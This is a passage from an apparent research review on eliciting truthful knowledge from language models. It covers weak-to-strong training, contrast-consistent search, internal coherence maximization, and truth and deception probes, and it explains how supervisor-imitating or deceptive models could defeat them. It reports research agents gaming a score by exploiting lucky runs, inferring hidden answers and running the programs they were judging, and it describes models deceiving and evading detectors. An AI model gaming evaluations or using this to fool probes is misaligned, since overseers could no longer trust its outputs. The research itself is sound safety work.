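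**Selecting labels that fit the student's representation (PGR 0.75).** This method selects which weak labels to train on without changing them. It uses the student's internal representation of each example to give the example a score with four parts. An example scores higher if a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict its weak label from the representation, if similar examples have the same label, if there are many similar examples, and if the teacher was fairly sure but not certain, at around 89 percent. The student then trains on the higher-scoring half, with equal numbers of each answer.

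This second method would be risky with human labels. If reviewers always trust a long list of reassuring studies, the wrong labels that result would score well on the first two parts of the method's measure, so the method would tend to keep them.

### How far the discoveries traveled

The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on the mathematics and programming data, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker there.

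The researchers also tried the Bayes' rule method in Anthropic's production system, training Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which chat replies are helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences between the paired replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because the model had to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that the method helps at this scale.

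The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. They picked out training runs that had done well by luck, inferred some hidden answers from how the score responded to their submissions, and found accidental patterns in the mathematics and programming data. Some ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. The researchers had already kept those two datasets out of the search because the agents could solve them without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours.

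The comparison with the human result is also uneven because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' versions. A fairer reading is that agents can search quickly for methods when a score exists. That score depends on ground truth, so the agents could not run the same search on the assessment of Agent N+1. A developer would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it transfers. The result with Sonnet 4 is the closest test of that transfer so far.

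### When the student is sure and wrong

The confidence loss and the Bayes' rule method both assume that when the student is confident, its prediction is more accurate than the teacher's label. Bootstrapping assumes that, at each step, the student's departures from its teacher are mostly improvements. The table applies the confidence loss, with α at 0.75, to three cases in which a teacher and a student judge whether an agent is safe.

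| Case | Truth | Teacher's probability of "safe" | Student's probability of "safe" | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student knows better | Safe | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Student is confidently wrong | Dangerous | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Student predicts the reviewers | Dangerous | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

The loss has the same inputs in the first two rows, so it protects the student's answer in both, and a correct warning from the teacher has little effect. A student could be confidently wrong because it picked up a common misconception in pretraining, or because the question is unlike anything it has learned. Something like this may explain why, on some datasets, larger models did worse and the confidence loss sometimes did harm. Weak opinions are a milder form of the problem. They left the method little to use in the case of programming and Sonnet 4.

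In the third row, the student has learned to answer as the reviewers would, so the method has no disagreement to protect and the student becomes more confident in the reviewers' mistake. Burns and colleagues tested a similar case by putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, and the confidence loss recovered less than 5 percent of the gap on average.

The Bayes' rule method has the same weakness in a less obvious form. It treats the student's opinion and the teacher's label as two pieces of evidence, but if the student is predicting what the reviewers would say, the method counts their opinion twice. Suppose the student gives a 90 percent chance that the agent is safe, and the method estimates that reviewers say "safe" about 80 percent of the time for safe agents and 30 percent for dangerous ones. After a reviewer says "safe", the method raises the chance that the agent is safe to 96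 percent. It would also estimate that the reviewers are reliable, because that estimate depends partly on whether the student agrees with them.

The other methods avoid this assumption by using correct answers from outside sources. Trust functions learn from labeled questions, Li and Cai's way of choosing teachers needs a few known answers, and Park and colleagues' method needs a checker. For Agent N+1, the known answers would have to come from older agents. If they showed that the student was usually right when it confidently disagreed with reviewers about those agents, that would be a reason to trust it further, as long as the new agent doesn't mislead the student in a way the older ones never did.

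## Can a model be steered toward the truth with no labels?

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels, so reviewers' mistakes about Agent N+1 cannot enter through the training data. But the developer then needs another way to distinguish the truth from everything else a pretrained model represents. The two best-known methods rely on coherence, meaning that true answers do not contradict one another.

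### Opposite answers to opposite statements

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). Collin Burns later led OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe on its activations in four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" cannot both be true.
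2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Each pair differs in its last word as well as in its truth, and this step is meant to remove the effect of the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true, by minimizing this loss:

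loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
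| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The probe's answer is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.75 in the first row.

The loss does not show which side is "true", because a probe that reversed every answer would be just as consistent. The researchers reported whichever direction was more accurate, which requires ground truth. They note that conjunctions could settle the question without it. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so whichever side the joined statement falls on must be the false one.

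Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, averaged 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on ground truth averaged 83.7 percent. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between those two methods.

Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that a probe can find a better answer than the one the model gives. The result is only weak evidence about deception, because the study did not test models that were lying. Questions with correct answers also had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop.

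### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

The argument for CCS depends on truth being one of very few features that are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many features are. For any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

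Their second theorem covers probes whose probabilities fall between 0 and 1. It shows that reversing a probe's answers on any chosen set of questions, so that 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, leaves the loss unchanged if the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. A probe for "the agent is safe" can therefore become a probe for "reviewers would call the agent safe" with the same loss.

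The theorems show that such probes exist, but a simple probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds. They compared it with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the largest differences in the activations, and the other method looks for the clearest groups.

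Researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With a 70-billion-parameter model, all the label-free methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on whether the review was positive. Many of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly.

In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model already trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times for the effect to be as clear.

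In the most worrying test, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion on the question but showed examples of how she sorted texts by topic. She sorted them correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on all other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer about companies.

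Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could detect whether the final word matches the one she used. That explanation fits the company test less easily.

They also found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their accuracy would predict. This suggests CCS's consistency term does little and both methods mostly find whatever is most salient. As a remedy, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting averages within each cluster. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt, it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

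### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues responded to this problem with internal coherence maximization (ICM), the search for a coherent set of labels that the first section described. It scores each set on mutual predictability, or how well the pretrained model can guess each label from the others, and on logical consistency, or the absence of contradictions. The score is:

U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

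The number α sets the balance between the two, and usually starts at 50.

The paper illustrates the score with two pairs of contradictory claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The table adds made-up probabilities to show how the score works. It uses natural logarithms and counts each contradictory pair twice, as the paper's formula does.

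| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first set of labels follows the ordinary meaning of "harmless", and the second reverses it. The third mixes the two, so each of its labels is a poor guide to the others. The last set scores highest. It calls everything true, which makes its labels very easy to predict, and the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset that. This problem came up in practice, so the method also repairs contradictions as it goes.

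Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long for thousands of examples. ICM starts with about eight examples that have random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, usually one with a logical connection to examples that already have labels.
2. Have the model label it, with all the current labels in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the pair and keep the one that scores best.
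4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. With the paper's settings, the search would keep a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61 percent of the time at the first step, but 2 percent of the time by the thousandth step. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

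### Results without human labels

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels ICM had found. The table compares their test accuracy with that of CCS and of the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a question about common misconceptions true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
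| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are ground truth, and ICM nearly matched them. For the third task, each reference label is one person's judgment, while the test used the majority view of four people.

A fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers chose it because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while ICM was right about 80 percent of the time, the same as training on ground truth. Labels based on the annotators' judgment could not have taught the model to do this well.

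The label-free reward model mentioned earlier was built from Claude 4 Sonnet with a variant of ICM that can handle longer texts. The variant splits the examples into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one group, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining one. An assistant trained with this reward model did as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how highly that model rated the answers, not how often the answers were true.

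The results for the reward models themselves were less favorable. With 5,000 unlabeled pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet version beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent on a standard benchmark, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two of the hardest parts of the benchmark, the model with 5,000 human labels reached 66 percent accuracy, while most of the others scored close to chance.

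ICM also did no better than chance on the earlier task of preferring poems that mention the sun, a feature the model had no reason to link to quality.

### Simpler methods come close

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, tested which parts of ICM matter. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labeled examples. Then feeding the model's own predictions back into the prompt as examples, and repairing contradictions at each round, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap without any search for mutually predictable labels.

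So ICM's strong results are less surprising than they seemed, and may say more about the benchmarks than about the method. Several details of the original experiments also made the results look better:

- **A leak on the misconceptions benchmark.** The consistency rule grouped answers by whether they were actually true or false. If the model recognized one answer in a group as obviously false, the rule gave the others the correct label too.
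- **A stray space in the prompts.** The original prompts ended with a space, which makes Llama models expect a number next. Removing it improved the results of asking directly. On the blog task, their own direct questions scored about 75 percent, compared with about 65 in the original paper, which left much less for ICM to recover.

With more data, the simple methods also stopped matching the results of training on correct labels. When the number of training examples rose from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50 to 55 percent. The paper attributes this to large fine-tuning runs teaching a model new things, which labels from the model itself cannot do.

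They could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code either, even with settings that the original authors confirmed. On the task of comparing replies, label accuracy reached about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search finished. Other researchers told them they had similar trouble.

### Data that looks more like the real problem

Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail where people hold consistent and salient false beliefs. Many of the same researchers, led by Canavan, tested methods under this condition and two others that ordinary benchmarks lack. They compared prompting with probes, including CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

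#### A feature more salient than truth

Two of these tests, the political statements and the mathematics problems with someone's opinion in the prompt, came up earlier. The opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one of the two solutions lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense lowered it by less than 2. More salient distractions seem to do more harm.

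In a third test, the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit. All but one of the label-free and easy-to-hard methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. The exception was a method that reuses the model's own predictions.

#### Training sets with few bad examples

A developer looking for dangerous behavior will mostly have examples of safe behavior, which is a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. CCS subtracts each group's average activation to remove the effect of the last word, and in this case that also removes the difference between truth and falsehood.

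CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct mathematical solutions, as expected. When trained only on incorrect ones, they did at least as well as on a balanced set, which the researchers did not expect and do not explain.

They also tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those sequences, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

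#### Questions without an answer

The last dataset mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and score the opinions near the middle. The researchers measured what share of the total spread in scores came from the mathematics problems. That share would be 50 percent if a method treated both kinds of question alike and close to 100 percent if it gave every opinion a middling score.

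Some methods did well on the mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 percent on the confidence measure. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, report that the method that reuses the model's predictions labeled all politically liberal answers correct. Agent N+1 would fail in a similar way if it gave a firm verdict on a question that the evidence cannot settle.

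### Two attempted fixes

The researchers first hoped that truth would be among the salient features, even if it wasn't the most salient. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the top principal components. They added the probes one at a time, reversing a probe's labels if it disagreed with the combination so far on most training examples.

The second was to combine label-free methods with easy labeled problems, which could rule out irrelevant features. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Another kept the large set of probes but weighted each by how well it did on the easy problems. With the paper's formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those problems would get about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

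Only the combinations of PCA probes followed accuracy more than political leaning on the political statements, and they did not do so on the online comments. No version of either fix scored above 0.75 on the malicious commands when almost all the training examples were safe, and none reached 60 percent on the confidence measure. Agreement among many probes may not help much if most of them pick up the same salient feature. Easy problems about the size of numbers also cannot rule out a feature that never varies in them, such as a reviewer's opinion.

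Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they required every model to answer without reasoning first. Some of the datasets are also artificial, particularly the one that mixes mathematics and politics. Other methods may therefore do better, but the results show that accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide.

### A coherent set of wrong answers

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate and repeated training on a model's own predictions all optimize, exactly or approximately, the probability that the pretrained model assigns to all the answers taken together. In this view, pretraining supplies the missing supervision.

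Coherence alone cannot separate the truth from a supervisor's worldview. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 comparisons between safety assessments. One possible set of labels follows the truth, and another follows what reviewers would conclude, including their trust in a long list of reassuring studies. Both sets can be free of contradictions, which leaves only mutual predictability to distinguish them. If the model predicts each true label from the others in its set with a probability of 0.90, and each reviewer's label with 0.92, the sums of log probabilities are −105 and −83. A method that maximizes coherence would therefore choose the reviewers' labels, and adding more comparisons would widen the gap.

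The figures are invented, and slightly different ones would favor the truth. But the comparison depends on which answers the model can predict more easily from one another, and a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human conclusions.

Removing the labels still helps, because flawed labels keep adding evidence in favor of imitating the supervisor. Without labels, the result depends on what is already most natural for the model.

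ICM scored 90.9 percent on common misconceptions, which suggests, even allowing for the leak, that it can favor true answers over popular errors. However, people have publicly corrected those misconceptions many times, so the pretraining data contained both the errors and the corrections. A mistake that all current reviewers make about Agent N+1 would have no published correction.

Stricter consistency checks might help, because real people contradict themselves and a model's representation of their beliefs might fail the checks. The tampering check in the vault example is one such check, and Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated ones among their untested ideas. Farquhar and colleagues are skeptical because they expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many simulated people, which would also pass consistency tests. One reply is that only a few features would pass, so researchers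 could list them all and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be so short, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

Wen and colleagues suggest that people still write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to judge which answers follow them better, and then use scalable oversight to check that the model has understood the principles as intended. This check brings back human judgment where it is needed, but it is only as good as the people and tools that carry it out.

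### Why nobody would notice

Every measure a developer can see during label-free training may look good even when the method has failed. The CCS loss is zero for a probe that detects an irrelevant word, and ICM's score is high for any set of answers the model can easily predict. The probes that labeled opinions as facts were also confident.

A probe can also do well on the questions people can check and still be wrong on others. In the company test, Farquhar and colleagues used only the texts on other topics to decide which side of each probe meant "true". The probes that had picked up Alice's opinion did well on those topics, so a developer who could check only those topics would have had little reason to suspect that these probes were wrong about companies.

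Even when a method works for a while, a developer without labels can't tell when it stops working. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM, they could see the accuracy of its labels fall from about 75 to 46 percent only because they had the correct answers. They did not report the peak accuracy as the method's result, because a developer without those answers would not know to stop there.

Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method tracks the wrong thing, it reports nothing unusual, just as it would if the systems were behaving well. They recommend testing new methods on data that resembles the intended use, with distracting features, few bad examples and questions with no answer. They also warn that a method could pass all these tests and still fail on a difficulty that nobody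 thought to include.

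## Can a model's internal activations show what it believes?

The label-free probes in the previous section often found a more salient feature rather than truth. Developers can instead train a probe on easy questions whose labels they trust, then apply it to hard questions, including ones the model may answer wrongly. They hope that the model works out the correct answer while producing its output, and that a probe can still find this answer when training has taught the model to say something else.

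### How a probe reads off an answer

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with a version of Llama that has 4,096 of these numbers per layer. They gave it statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and recorded the activations at the final full stop. Their probe subtracts the average activations, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score *s*:

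probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

A probe score of 2 means an 88 percent chance that a statement is true, and −2 means 12 percent. Researchers call the probe's weights a "truth direction" because the score measures how far the activations lie along one direction. A probe this simple cannot work out facts such as where Paris is, so if it separates true statements from false ones it has never seen, it must be using a distinction that the model has already made.

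Distinguishing true from false statements can help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models (2025)* uses a toy model trained on sequences that each contain two factual statements, either both correct or both random. If the first statement is correct, the model can predict the second more confidently. The toy model developed a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence.

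### Models that err when a name appears

To test whether a probe can contradict a model's output, researchers need a model that represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without the name, where the outputs were right, and tested them on prompts with it, where the outputs were wrong.

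They measured AUROC, this time for ranking true answers above false ones. The best method, ordinary logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers like those used in contrast-consistent search, recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's own outputs scored 0.95 without the name and 0.45 with it, recovering 89 percent of that gap would give the probe an AUROC of about 0.90 on the prompts where the model errs.

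When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, the probes recovered 75 percent. This test most closely matches how a developer would use the probes on Agent N+1.

Probes worked best in the middle layers. Later layers may be preparing the model's answer, as they seemed to do in the earlier experiment with cats and dogs. A second detector, which looked for unusual internal activity, flagged untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95.

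### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

A probe can be almost perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on and still fail on a slightly different kind. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities. From the fourth layer on, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

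An account by Bürger and colleagues explains how this happens. Truth affects the activations along two directions. One works the same way for all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains "not". Let *g* be the strength of the general effect and *r* the strength of the reversing one, and suppose the directions are at right angles. A probe trained only on plain statements learns to look for both effects together:

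score of a true plain statement = g² + r²

score of a true negated statement = g² − r²

If *r* is larger than *g*, the second score is negative and the probe classifies the statement as false. Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation linked to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the two were about equal. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger, and the same probe worked on both kinds of statement.

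Probes also have trouble with statements that are harder to check. They could read truth from early layers for simple facts, but only from later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes transferred much less well when statements took a few steps to check. An assessor would have to combine evidence in several steps to judge whether Agent N+1 is scheming, so a probe trained on settled facts might not work on that question.

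### Transfer to other subjects, formats and models

Training a probe on varied data seems to help it transfer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs (2024)* notes that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may fit their accidental features, and reports that training on more than 40 diverse datasets improved transfer. But in preliminary tests, Canavan and colleagues saw little benefit from adding more sets of simple statements to their number comparisons, perhaps because the additions were too similar.

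Changing the format hurt the probe's performance less in another test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)* applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.99 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Probes can also keep working after a model is trained further. *Social Priors (2026)* fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and then applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions. AUROC on new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But with false positives limited to 1 percent, the probe typically caught only half of the statements it was meant to detect. A developer who screens thousands of claims might need a limit at least that strict.

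Some of the fine-tuned models were trained to accept one account of the world and reject three others. The probe scores matched this training in all 12 cases the researchers could test. Negating a claim from the accepted account lowered its score, and negating a claim from a rejected account raised it.

A probe for belief should behave this way, but that is a problem for anyone using it to find the truth. If training on reviewers' verdicts changes the assessor's beliefs about Agent N+1 as well as its answers, the probe will show the reviewers' conclusion. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes? (2025)* similarly suggests that truth probes detect a model's own judgment, which can differ from the correct answer.

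### Probes for deception

A developer may care more about whether the model is trying to mislead than about whether each claim is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)* describes a common way to train a deception probe. The model receives a prompt to act as an honest or a deceptive person, and the same sentence, such as one about the blue whale, follows both prompts. The probe learns to distinguish the activations produced under the two prompts.

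Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on scenarios in which a model deceives without being told to, such as by hiding insider trading. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

However, a probe can score highly by detecting the wrong feature. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs (2026)* points out that if only the system prompt differs between the honest and deceptive examples, a probe can learn whatever style that prompt produces. *Rift (2026)* trained a probe on lies about geography and found that it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead.

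von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on this point. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some from the ordinary assistant and some from the model playing one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the hardest version, they placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing the prompt. Many of the probes failed.

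The researchers then built three datasets in which truth and a possible substitute for it point in opposite directions.

| What the probe may be reading | How the dataset separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the answer is | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the likelier one |
| What the character believes | The character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt does not tell the model to say so |
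| Whether the answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them |

All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and had the best overall results. Because the same team designed the tests and the probe, this result shows that training data can remove a known substitute for belief, but not how the probe would handle one that nobody has identified.

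A probe may also miss harmful behavior that the model does not represent as wrong. Haralambiev found that probes caught a model trained to be hostile on one topic but largely missed a second model whose training included justifications for the same hostility.

### Testing a detector without known cases of deception

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. The label depends on what the model believes and wants, which is rarely clear from a transcript alone.

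Some apparent deception may be only a habit. Smith and colleagues compare a model trained to answer wrongly when the user is called Alice to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly skeptical owner has probably learned a routine and is not reasoning about what the owner thinks. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what it can infer about its listener. The quirky models resemble the Alice model, so a method's success on them is little evidence that it would work on a model that plans its deception.

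In other cases the model may be playing a role. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a detector doesn't flag deception here, the detector might be broken, or there might be no attempt to deceive anyone.

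A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case the false claim is an honest mistake.

Several workarounds help only in part:

- **Written reasoning.** When a model states in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, the label is clear. But a test set built this way treats all unstated deception as honest.
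- **Implanted beliefs.** Researchers can fine-tune a model on documents that present a false claim as true. They then have to check whether the model really believes it, which is the original problem.
- **Deception in real use.** Actions reveal more than words, but they also have more possible explanations. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute of models manipulating real people to advance their objectives, so better examples may be appearing.

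Developers could also train detectors on simple deception and hope they generalize. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether this would work, though they do not claim it would fail. They add that a developer would need evidence that a detector works before halting a deployment because of its warning.

Using a probe to detect deception also assumes that different acts of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack but has no internal representation of it, because it chooses each move with a new search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior with no single internal feature for a probe to find.

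### Truth or what people believe

The main objection to truth probes is that people can label only questions whose answers they know, so a probe for "informed people believe this" fits the labels as well as a probe for truth. This remains true even if developers remove every substitute in the table above. The two reporters in the vault example fit their labels equally well for the same reason. *Truth-value judgment in language models (2024)* acknowledges that it is hard to separate a model's supposed beliefs from commonly held ones.

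There is some evidence that models represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a second probe to recognize what people in a past era believed, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's. But the models' training data included later corrections of that era's mistakes, as it did for the common misconceptions in the previous section, so this result does not show that a model would keep the views of today's reviewers separate from the truth.

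A model's truth direction might come from representing reliable people. In a toy experiment, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models (2023)* trained models on equations from four speakers. A probe for truth carried over to new operations when the truthful speakers formed a recognizable group, but generalized arbitrarily when each speaker was truthful about different operations. If large models work the same way, their truth direction may represent what a reliable speaker would say. It would then distinguish a scientist's claims from a flat-earther's, but it would not identify facts that every scientist has missed.

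The tests by von Klinski and colleagues cannot detect this problem. The researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says. On every question they kept, the truth agreed with educated opinion. If the ordinary assistant is itself a supervisor imitator, its normal answer is the reviewers' conclusion, and a detector built to this definition would not flag that answer as a lie, even if it were false.

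### How a quirk differs from learned imitation

A quirky model does resemble a supervisor imitator in important ways. Both represent the right answer internally but give a systematically wrong one, and in both cases the probe has only correct outputs to learn from. The 89 percent result is good evidence that a probe can read something other than the answer the model is about to give.

But the researchers knew the right answer to every question they used, so informed opinion and truth agreed there too. The quirk was a rule for one named character, and a probe that tracked what informed people believe would have done just as well as one that tracked the truth.

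Quirky models also differ from imitators in the prompts used to train the probe. A quirky model is trained to answer correctly whenever the name is absent, so its activations represent the correct answer in the probe's training examples. An imitator may reach even its correct answers by predicting what its reviewers would say. Its activations on easy questions might then depend little on the truth, and the probe would learn from whatever produced the answers.

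Timing probably matters as well. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the errors into models that had finished pretraining, which may have left the original knowledge largely intact. By contrast, a language model learns to predict human judgments throughout pretraining, alongside the facts. Among the password-locked models, those locked from the start were harder to unlock, which hints at the effect of timing.

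Other artificial test models have a similar limitation. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its internal workings. They could confirm each success because they had chosen the word.

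## What evidence could tell a truthful model from a good imitator?

Researchers can confirm that they have recovered a model's secret word because they chose the word. To tell a truthful model from one that imitates its supervisor, they need questions that the supervisor gets wrong and someone else can answer correctly. When the supervisor is right, both models give the same answer, so overall accuracy does little to distinguish them.

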